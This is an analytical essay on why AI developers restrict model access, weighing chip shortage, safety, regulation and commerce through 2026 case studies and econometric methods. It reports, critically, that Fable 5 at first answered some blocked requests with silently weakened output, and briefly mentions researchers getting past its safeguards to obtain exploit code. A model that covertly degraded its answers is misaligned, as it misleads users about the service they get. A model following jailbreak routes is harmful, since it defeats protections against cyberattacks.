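Once a developer offers a model, an assessor can also study who may use it, for what purposes, how much and at what price. Most of these terms are public, and deliberate withholding tends to produce different terms than shortages do.

| Cause | Usual form of the restriction | What usually lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce serving capacity | Caps on quantity, tighter limits at busy hours, queues and higher prices, whatever the topic | Paying more, waiting for a quieter hour, or new chips |
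| Safety | Vetting of customers and blocks on particular subjects | Proof of who the customer is and why they need access, or better safeguards |
| Regulation | Lines drawn by country or nationality | A licence, an approval or a change in the rules |
| Commerce | Bans on resale and on building rival products, measures against copying the model, limits on heavy users of flat-rate plans | A different contract, or paying for each use |

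Generating a token takes as much computation for a poem as for a cyberattack, so a developer that is short of chips has to reduce the total number of tokens or move users away from the busiest hours. Danger depends on what the user wants and who the user is, so safety restrictions tend to target particular requests or users. Instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous at any hour and at any price. Governments mostly have authority over places and people, so their rules tend to follow borders and citizenship. Commercial limits protect revenue. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses $1,000 worth of tokens is a bad deal for the developer even when it has plenty of chips.

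### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Any paying customer could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted defenders of important software who already had the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same parameters. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

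The difference is in the safeguard classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, if Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Business customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

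The two versions cost the same, so customers could not pay more to avoid the blocks. The blocks would also have saved few chips. Anthropic reported that the blocks affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable. If prices roughly follow compute, moving all those sessions to Opus would free less than 2.5 percent of the compute. Anthropic also gave up some revenue, because it does not charge for requests that Fable refuses before writing anything (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

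Anthropic announced a different kind of limit the same day. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include Fable in their plans again. This limit applied to every subject, and subscribers could pay to lift it, as one would expect in a shortage. But businesses that paid per token had full access from the first day, so the limit affected only flat-rate customers, which also fits a commercial motive.

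Including a model in subscriptions for only two weeks is an odd way to ration chips, because it gives people a reason to use the model heavily before the period ends. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was using Fable to find bugs in a 200,000-line project while the subscription still covered it. Anthropic said demand would be hard to predict. Most likely, it had enough chips for two weeks of heavy use but did not want to promise flat-rate access for longer.

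### Which blocks fit safety and which also fit commerce

The cybersecurity block fits a safety motive best. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, while vetted defenders could use the same abilities at the same price. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request, and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The block also has a commercial side, because Anthropic has its own security product, Claude Security, which now runs on a later Mythos model. A security firm that fails the vetting has to compete with that product using weaker tools.

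The biology and chemistry block covered most requests in those fields, including harmless ones. Anthropic blocked these subjects because, although it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, it found this much less clear than for earlier models. It openly said that it had accepted overly broad classifiers so that it could launch sooner. A biologist who got a weaker answer to a routine question was therefore affected by commercial haste as well as by concern about weapons. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, attributed the timing of the launch to growing confidence in the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, pointed out that the launch also came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale.

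Safety and commercial motives could both explain the block on distillation. Anthropic said it worried that developers in authoritarian countries would copy Fable's abilities into models without proper safeguards. But a copy would also be a cheaper rival, whether or not it was safe. Anthropic planned programmes to let security teams and biologists apply to have blocks lifted, but announced none for distillation. The lack of such a programme slightly favours the commercial explanation, though there may be few harmless reasons to copy someone else's model on a large scale.

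The most disputed block concerned help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The launch post didn't mention this block, but the system card gave two reasons for it: Anthropic did not want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Both reasons predated the launch, since Anthropic had described the risk in a February report and the ban was older than Fable.

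At first, Fable would still answer blocked requests, but less well and without the user knowing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to the original wording quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. AI researchers were furious. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within a day and promised to make the block visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus, as they do for the other subjects.

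Secrecy may have had a safety purpose, since people trying to get around a classifier learn less from a silent refusal than from a visible one. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not use the same method against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research. *Behold Mythos!* compares the block to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival programs on Windows. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the motive may be partly competitive but considers it legitimate anyway.

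We can separate a safety motive from a commercial one by asking whether a rival with excellent safeguards could get permission. Anthropic offered no way to do so, and its terms ban competing products whether or not they are safe. A commercial motive therefore explains this block at least as well as a safety motive does. A chip shortage does not explain it, because 0.03 percent of traffic uses almost no chips.

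### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI also restricts some models to customers who pass a review, an arrangement it calls trusted access. On 16 April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, for approved business customers in the United States. To qualify, an organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff on secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). None of these conditions concerns how much the customer will use or pay. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

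OpenAI's restrictions on its cyber models are easier to interpret. *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access. Everyone gets the default GPT-5.5. Verified defenders get a version with more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for jobs such as breaking into a client's systems with the client's consent. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. It probably needs about as many chips per answer, so keeping it from most customers would save little compute. When the default model blocks a request, OpenAI invites the user to apply for verification, not to buy a more expensive plan.

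According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's current rules also require security teams to be verified before using advanced cyber abilities, even on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which rank below Fable and Mythos in its range. If vetting were a way to save chips, Anthropic would have little reason to apply it to its smaller models or limit it to one subject.

### Where the patterns mislead

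Vetting also suits a developer with too few chips, so it helps to look at how the developer treats the customers it has approved. In a shortage, we would expect them to face tight quotas too. In November 2026, Anthropic was offering vetted customers a fast mode for Mythos 5.2 at twice the normal price. Faster service lowers each chip's total output, so Anthropic evidently did not badly need to save chips on this group.

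Prices also fell while the vetting stayed in place. A million output tokens cost $125 with Mythos Preview in April, $50 with Mythos 5 in June and $40 with Mythos 5.2 in November. When Anthropic released upgraded versions in September, it adjusted Fable's safeguards but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If high running costs had been the reason for vetting, Anthropic would probably have relaxed it as the model became cheaper.

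High prices are a weak safety measure, though a developer might defend them as one because they can screen out casual users. At $125 per million tokens, 10 million tokens of output cost $1,250, which would not stop a criminal who hoped to extort a million dollars. A high price without vetting is therefore better evidence of scarcity or commercial motives than of concern about safety.

Some conditions turn customers away without any cap or block. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for attacks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to submit its private questions on those terms. The rule lowers demand, but a company trying to save chips would be unlikely to start by turning away customers with confidential data.

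Restrictions that follow national borders can also mislead readers about their cause. Regulation tends to produce this pattern. After US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it first for a set of US organisations. GPT-Rosalind's US launch looked similar, but OpenAI may have found American laboratories easier to vet or sell to.

### Has the model quietly become worse?

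A developer could also use fewer chips without announcing any limit, by running a less precise version of the model or cutting its reasoning time. Everyone would then get slightly worse answers. Claude users suspected this in August 2025 and again in spring 2026, and Anthropic published an explanation each time.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) stated that the company never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to three bugs. The first, starting on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The second, a faulty setting introduced on 25 August, caused models to put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.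 The third sometimes made a model drop the most likely next token.

The details support Anthropic's account. Stray Thai characters save no compute, and the problems began with software changes, not with daily peaks in demand. Part of the fix was a more exact way of choosing tokens, which made the system slightly less efficient. But nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the three bugs don't rule out that the company also saved compute in other ways.

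The complaints of 2026 came that spring, during outages and usage limits that were stricter at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough compute (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic denied degrading its models to manage demand. On 23 April it traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in its programming tool, Claude Code (Anthropic 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

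On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, so the model thought less before answering. In Anthropic's own tests, this had made the answers slightly worse. On 26 March it tried to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted reasoning at every later step, so the model became forgetful. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which lowered one test score by 3 percent. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that users' complaints were based on real problems, though the models themselves had not caused them.

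Anthropic said it lowered effort mainly for speed, because the program had sometimes seemed frozen. It added that lower effort made users' limits last longer. All three changes were attempts to save time or tokens, so a shortage could also explain them. The bug, however, made the system process stored text again, which used more compute.

The changes did not affect businesses that connected directly to the model and paid per token. A developer short of chips would want to reduce usage by flat-rate subscribers, who would still pay the same. But a product team that was only adjusting its own tool would also have left those businesses unaffected. Anthropic announced the new default in a pop-up, and Claude Code users could change it back, so it is a poor example of a secret cut.

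In 2025 Anthropic denied reducing quality because of demand, whereas in 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering a model's effort does not change the model itself, so the 2026 statement could be true even if a shortage had prompted the reduction.

### Testing for hidden reductions

If outsiders suspect that a model has gotten worse, they can give it the same tasks at different hours for several weeks. If the developer lowers quality when its servers are full, scores should dip at busy times every working day and recover at night. A bug or a new default should cause a sudden drop on the day of a software change that persists at all hours.

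Small drops take many runs to detect. If the model passes a share p₁ of its tasks at quiet times and p₂ at busy times, a common approximation is:

runs at each time = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose the model normally passes 70 percent of tasks but only 50 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If that happens to 16 percent of requests, as in the worst hour of August 2025, the average falls to 66.8 percent and the tester needs about 3,300 runs at each time. If it happens to 0.8 percent of requests, the tester needs about 1.3 million. Anthropic's own tests unsurprisingly missed the bug at first.

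A daily pattern is easier to detect than one bad hour because the tester can pool results across days. With 110 runs at a busy time and 110 at a quiet time, 30 working days are enough to detect the larger of these two drops. Comparing results task by task further reduces the number needed.

The tester should keep the effort setting fixed. They should also use several accounts, because in 2025 a user whose request had gone to the wrong server tended to be sent back there. They should test both the subscription product and the direct connection, and record speed and token counts. Slower answers of the same quality at busy hours are ordinary congestion. Shorter reasoning and lower scores at those hours would suggest that the developer was saving compute.

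With Fable, the tester also has to record which model answered. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable's safeguards intervened in about 35 percent of cases. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus had stepped in, though the two sets may not have been equally hard. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93 to 56 percent when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Anthropic can adjust the safeguard classifiers at any time, so a tester looking for hidden cuts in capability should choose tasks that don't trigger those classifiers.

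Comparing scores from different hours cannot reveal a cut that applies all day. To detect one, a tester needs scores from the week the model came out, which someone who starts testing only after users complain will not have.

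## Using sudden changes in supply to separate causes

Records from before a change are just as useful when a developer suddenly gains or loses compute. An assessor can learn about a restriction's cause from what happens to it after a supply shock, a sudden change in the compute, chips or power a developer can get. A restriction that exists because chips are scarce should loosen when more chips arrive, but one that exists because the model is dangerous should stay the same, since more chips don't make the model any safer.

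Economists call such events natural experiments. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes them as outside events that resemble random assignment. One of its examples is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, which changed access in one country without changing anyone's supply of chips. To study scarcity, an assessor needs a change in chip supply while the rules stay the same.

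### Comparing two changes

It isn't enough to look at one developer before and after it gets new chips, because its limits might have changed anyway. Comparing it with another developer afterwards isn't enough either, because the two may always have differed. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The formula is:

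effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose developer A gets new chips and raises its customers' weekly allowance from 100 units to 180. In the same month, developer B, which got no new chips, raises its allowance from 100 to 120 because better software lets it serve more people. The estimated effect of the chips is (180 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 60 units. Looking only at developer A would give an estimate of 80.

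The estimate is right only if A's allowance would also have risen by 20 units without the chips. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The two developers can start from different levels, but then the choice of scale matters. If the chips did nothing and both allowances grew by 10 percent, A's from 100 to 110 and the other developer's from 1,000 to 1,100, subtracting the changes in units gives an effect of −90, while subtracting the percentage changes gives zero.

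The method also assumes that A did not react before the "after" period began. If people respond to an announcement, Baker and colleagues start that period at the announcement rather than on the day the change takes effect. Finally, A's new chips must not affect B. If customers leave B for A once A has room for them, B can relax its limits too, and the estimate is too small.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) is a clear example. Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers compared how petitions changed in the two groups during those weeks, and found that they changed in parallel again once Australians had the tool.

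### The SpaceX deal of 6 May 2026

In late March 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time (LongYield, *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis*, 2026). *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (The Letter Two, 2026) compared the company's advice on when to use Claude to a utility asking residents to save power. Anthropic's core services were up only about 99.1 percent of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

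On 6 May Anthropic announced its agreement with SpaceX for all the compute at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. It expected to have the site's roughly 220,000 chips within the month. The same day, it relaxed three sets of limits. The table shows them alongside two restrictions that did not change, with the earlier level of each numerical limit set to 100.

| Restriction | Before 6 May | On 6 May |
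|---|---|---|
| Lower peak-hour limits in Claude Code, Pro and Max plans | In force | Removed |
| Five-hour limits in Claude Code, most paid plans | 100 | 200 |
| Rate limits on Opus for software that connects directly | 100 | Considerably higher |
| Weekly limits in Claude Code | 100 | 100 |
| General availability of Mythos Preview | No | No |

The peak-hour cut is the clearest case of scarcity. Anthropic introduced it when demand exceeded its server capacity, applied it only at the busiest hours, and dropped it about six weeks later, on the day it announced more chips.

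The Opus limits probably had the same cause. Businesses that connect directly pay for each token, so Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to turn their requests away. Safety probably wasn't the reason either, since any paying customer could already use Opus, and the new limits let them use more of it on any subject.

The reason for the five-hour limits is less clear, because capping heavy users of flat-rate plans also makes commercial sense. Doubling these limits on 6 May also gave the heaviest users less than it seems, because the weekly limits stayed the same at first. Suppose a subscriber could use 100 units a week, and the five-hour limit rose from 10 units to 20. The subscriber would then run out for the week after five full sessions instead of ten. On 13 May, Anthropic raised the weekly limits by 50 percent as a temporary promotion, which it later extended to 19 July and then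 to 31 August. The extensions suggest that it had the capacity for the extra use, although ending a popular offer would also have annoyed customers.

The formula gives the largest possible contrast for Mythos Preview. If general access counts as 0 before and after, the five-hour limits rose by (200 − 100) − (0 − 0) = 100 points more than access to Mythos did. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 7 May 2026) described sceptics who suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos because it could not handle the demand. If a small shortage had been the only obstacle, the new chips should have removed it. Under the latest-date model, the lack of change means either that something besides chips was holding Mythos back or that the new chips were too few for a public launch. It does not establish that the other obstacle was safety.

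### Problems with the May comparison

The new limits took effect before most of the chips arrived. SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), described Anthropic's capacity as "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". Anthropic may have been keeping chips in reserve and felt able to use them once it had a contract for more. Or it may have wanted good news for its developer conference, which took place the same day. If Anthropic had promised customers more than its servers could handle, outage records should show failures becoming more common in May and then rarer as the chips arrived.

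The new limits were also generous compared with the new supply. If each of the 220,000 chips was roughly equal to an H100, they added about 18 percent to the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. That could still be enough to double a limit, because most subscribers never reach it. If those who did accounted for a fifth of all use and then doubled their use, total use would rise by 20 percent.

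SpaceX was one of several new suppliers. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That averages about $920 million a month, compared with the $1.25 billion a month that Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported for SpaceX. Anthropic had also recently signed a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. In May it added capacity at a second SpaceX site and signed a $1.8 billion agreement with Akamai, another cloud provider, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. These deals make it hard to tell how much SpaceX's chips contributed, but they matter less for deciding between scarcity and safety as explanations, because chips from any supplier relieve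 a shortage.

Demand was growing even faster than supply. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis, Fortune (2026) reported. Over three months, 80-fold annual growth means that usage roughly tripled:

80^(1/4) = about 3.0, compared with 10^(1/4) = about 1.8 in the plan

Anthropic therefore ended the quarter with about 1.7 times the load it had planned for. Rising demand normally forces a developer to tighten its limits. Anthropic loosened them, so the new supply probably had a larger effect than the change in limits suggests. For Mythos, the surge in demand weakens the case against scarcity, because customers of the older models could have used up all the new chips.

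Anthropic had already decided who would benefit from the new chips. Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). If none of the new compute went to Mythos, its supply did not change, and we cannot expect its restrictions to have changed. A developer may also assign new chips to research. The assumption that one product's chips do not affect the other is also false, because a chip running Claude Code cannot serve Mythos at the same time.

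Government policy changed in the same weeks. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing both security and a lack of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. That opposition would have given Anthropic a reason to wait even if it had unlimited chips and complete safeguards.

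Allowing for these problems, the May comparison is good evidence that scarcity caused the peak-hour cut and the Opus limits, but weak evidence about Mythos. The comparison also covers only one event at one company, so there is no sensible way to calculate a margin of error. A second event of this kind was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 launch, when access widened soon after Sam Altman said more chips would arrive. An assessor could look for others.

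### Drawing the causes as a diagram

A causal diagram helps to separate these problems. It has a point for each factor and an arrow wherever one factor directly affects another. Here the factors are demand, compute, safety policy, regulation and access, and we want to measure the arrow from compute to access. The other factors are potential sources of error.

| Arrow | How the effect works |
|---|---|
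| Demand → access | More users share the same chips, so the developer tightens limits |
| Demand → compute | A developer that is turning customers away buys more chips |
| Safety policy → access | The developer vets customers or blocks subjects |
| Safety policy → compute | Safeguard classifiers take chips that could serve users |
| Regulation → access | A government objects to a release |
| Regulation → compute | Export controls limit which chips a developer can buy |
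| Compute → regulation | Officials oppose wider access because they doubt there are enough chips |

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both compute and access. In May, demand led Anthropic to seek more chips and also put pressure on the limits that those chips were supposed to help relax. Someone who plotted the number of chips against the strictness of limits might find that both rose in early 2026 and conclude that buying chips makes developers stricter.

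Regulation and safety policy can confound the comparison in the same way, since each affects both compute and access. The model's abilities belong in the diagram too. A model that is much better at finding software flaws attracts customers, worries the developer's safety staff and gets the government's attention, so demand, safety policy and regulation can all change in the week it is announced.

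The table has arrows in both directions between compute and regulation, which would make the diagram circular. Adding dates solves this. Anthropic's compute in April affected the White House's objection in late April, which could affect access in May.

An assessor can adjust for a confounder by comparing products or periods in which it was about the same, but it would be a mistake to do this with a consequence of the new chips. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second, a figure that Financial Express took from the revised prospectus. Part of the increase came from customers whom Anthropic could serve only because it had more chips, so an assessor who adjusted for revenue as a measure of demand would remove some of the effect they were trying to measure.

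The White House objection raises a similar difficulty. If officials objected partly because compute was short, then the shortage caused part of the delay that looks regulatory. Comparing only cases with the same government policy would leave out that part of the shortage's effect.

### Shocks that have nothing to do with safety

When confounders are hard to measure, economists look for an instrument, which here means something outside the developer's control that changes supply and has no other connection with access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service staff at Alibaba, states two conditions for a valid instrument. The instrument must be unrelated to other factors that affect the outcome (independence), and it must affect the outcome only through the cause under study (exclusion). It must also change that cause noticeably.

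Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used ChatGPT outages as an instrument to test whether students learn less when they let ChatGPT do their homework. Students who rely on it may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. In two programming courses with 113 students, they measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's code and recorded which students were working during an outage. On a grading scale from 0 to 1, a simple comparison linked copying to a grade 0.18 higher on the current question and 0.02 lower on later ones. When they used only the variation that outages caused, the benefit on the current question disappeared and the loss on later questions grew to 0.06. They also had to adjust for the time each student took, because slower students are more likely to be working when an outage happens.

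A data-centre failure can serve the same purpose for access restrictions. Suppose a cooling system breaks and a developer loses 10 percent of its serving capacity for two weeks. Its limits fall by 8 percent compared with those of a similar developer. The estimate is:

change in access ÷ change in compute = 8% ÷ 10% = 0.8

So each 1 percent loss of compute reduces access by about 0.8 percent, and 20 percent more chips should raise the limits by about 16 percent, if gains have the same proportional effect as losses. If the developer responds to the cooling failure by tightening a cap it had described as a safety measure, and restores the old level once the cooling works again, then a shortage of chips explains at least part of that cap. If vetted customers see no change, the result is harder to interpret, because the developer may be maintaining their access by cutting everyone else's.

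The cause of an outage affects how well it works as an instrument. Lehmann and colleagues could use outages in general because a few Dutch students had no influence on how busy ChatGPT was. Someone studying OpenAI's own limits could not, because heavy demand can both crash the servers and lead the company to tighten limits. Storms, power cuts and broken cooling equipment are better instruments. A cyberattack is a poor one because it may also prompt the developer to restrict dangerous models.

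The SpaceX deal passes only part of this test. Elon Musk said Colossus 1 was available because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a move unrelated to Anthropic's safety policy. But he also said he was comfortable leasing it only after he had spent time with Anthropic's staff and none of them had set off his "evil detector", Ji reported. Anthropic's attitude to safety may therefore have helped it get the chips. The deal also committed Anthropic to paying $1.25 billion a month, which gave it a commercial reason to attract more use. The exclusion condition fails because the deal could lead to looser limits through this incentive as well as through the added chips.

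A chip rule is a worse test when a government issues it together with a safety rule. Suppose that on the same day a government restricts chip sales and orders developers to vet users of hacking tools, and access to one such tool then falls by 40 percent. The chip rule could account for all of the fall, half of it or none, and the data would look the same. Announcing the rules on different days doesn't help if the same incident prompted both. The assessor can start to separate their effects only if the rules affect different developers or take effect far enough apart. For example, if the chip rule applied only to developers in one country and the vetting rule applied everywhere, comparing those developers with developers elsewhere would separate out the effect of the chip rule.

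### Choosing comparison products and time windows

1. List the restrictions before checking which of them loosened, and write down what scarcity, safety, regulation and commerce would each predict. Otherwise it is tempting to call whatever loosened "scarcity" and whatever stayed "safety", which makes the test circular.
2. Date the shock in stages. For SpaceX these are the announcement on 6 May, the ramp in May and June, and the later additions, which Anthropic expects to have in full by December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A usage limit can respond to a promise of chips, but the public launch of a large model may have to wait for the chips themselves.
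3. Choose a comparison product that needs similar chips and attracts similar demand, but whose restriction probably has a different cause. Two versions of one model are ideal. Check that the new compute could have gone to either.
4. Add a rival developer that sells a similar product and had no new chips. The assessor can calculate the difference between two products at each company and subtract one result from the other, which economists call a triple difference. This removes changes in demand that affected the whole industry.
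5. Start the "before" window after the last major rule change. For the May comparison, late March to 5 May gives about six weeks. February would be a poor month to include, because Anthropic's revenue grew by 88 percent in that month alone, according to a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).
6. End the "after" window before the next major change. Here that means 8 June, the day before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.
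7. Repeat the calculation with a false date, such as 15 April. If a similar difference appears when no chips arrived, the trends were not parallel.
8. Move the ends of the windows and change the comparison product. If the conclusion changes, report that.

The last step matters a great deal for Mythos. Access did not widen in a window that ends on 31 May, but on 2 June Anthropic extended the vetted programme to about 150 more organisations, according to the blogger eido-askayo (2026) in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift in Frontier AI*. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to all paying customers. An assessor who included those two weeks could reasonably think that a shortage of chips had partly held up access, although Anthropic had also been working on its safeguards.

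Autumn offers stronger evidence against a chip shortage than anything that happened in May, because demand was growing more slowly. Blodget put Anthropic's monthly revenue growth at 4 percent in September. Use may have grown faster than revenue, because Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20 percent that month. If it had cut all its prices by that much for the whole month, 4 percent more revenue would have meant 30 percent more tokens (1.04 ÷ 0.8 = 1.3). SpaceX was still adding capacity, yet in November Anthropic was still vetting customers who wanted Mythos's full cyber abilities.

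## Government orders, requests and approvals

New chips also won't speed up the release of a model that a government is holding back. Officials can delay a release without using any legal power, and the company may prefer to call the delay cooperation, so an assessor has to establish how strong the government's influence was. The table lists four degrees of influence.

| Degree of influence | Documents that would prove it | Behaviour that would support it |
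|---|---|---|
| Binding order | A dated letter that cites a legal power, and later a licence or a letter withdrawing the order | The developer stops at once, even at great cost, and resumes when the order ends |
| Request | A message from officials, or statements from both sides confirming it | Access widens when officials agree, although no law prevents the developer from going ahead |
| Voluntary review | An agreement, and records of when officials received the model and reported back | Officials have the model before customers do, and the developer waits for them to finish |
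| The company's own caution in expectation of rules | Legal advice or board papers from before the decision that discuss the expected rule | The developer holds back only where the rule would apply |

A company's claim that a government made it restrict access is weak evidence on its own, because the company can use that claim to hide a shortage or an unfinished product. Confirmation from officials is better evidence. The timing of a restriction's end is often more useful still, since a developer that restores access the day after an official letter was probably waiting for that letter.

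### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The events of summer 2026 began with a White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get it early. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

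Under the order, the 30-day review comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described it as coming before the public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's. If officials get a model on 1 September, partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December, the review takes 30 days but the public gets the model 91 days after officials do. An assessor who counted back 30 days from the public launch would look for the review in November instead of September.

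A law firm noted on Mondaq that the government had earlier planned on 90 days, and that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice. Within four weeks, two companies had reason to agree with the second point.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when nobody leaves the country.

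The directive did not bar Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is convincing for Fable, which had a huge number of users. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and foreign staff may use an American company's account. Under the but-for test, the order and the inability to check nationality were therefore both causes of American users' loss of access, since they would have kept it if either had been absent.

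The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners used. Anthropic could perhaps have checked the partners' staff within days. But it also had to keep its own foreign engineers away from the model, and a mistake could have broken export law, so waiting for official permission was reasonable.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws, and in one case write code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exploit test, every other model it tried could produce the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor. The order plainly caused the loss of access, whether or not it was justified.

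Access returned in three steps:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, citing "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export them.
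- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms, with the cloud companies' versions to follow.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick also confirmed the change publicly. The case therefore has nearly all the evidence an assessor could want of a binding order: a date and time, a legal power, a withdrawal letter and agreement between the two sides. The licence wording also shows how an export rule can work as a release permit. The executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days before the directive, but that clause limited only the section on reviewing frontier models, and the government used a different power.

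Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and compute for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. They may have helped to end the suspension, but Anthropic did not call them conditions for lifting the controls.

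From the day Fable returned until 7 July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to buy usage credits. Like the similar limit at Fable's launch, this points to scarcity or a commercial choice. The government was involved in Fable's restrictions from 12 to 30 June, so an assessor should not attribute the later usage limits to it.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

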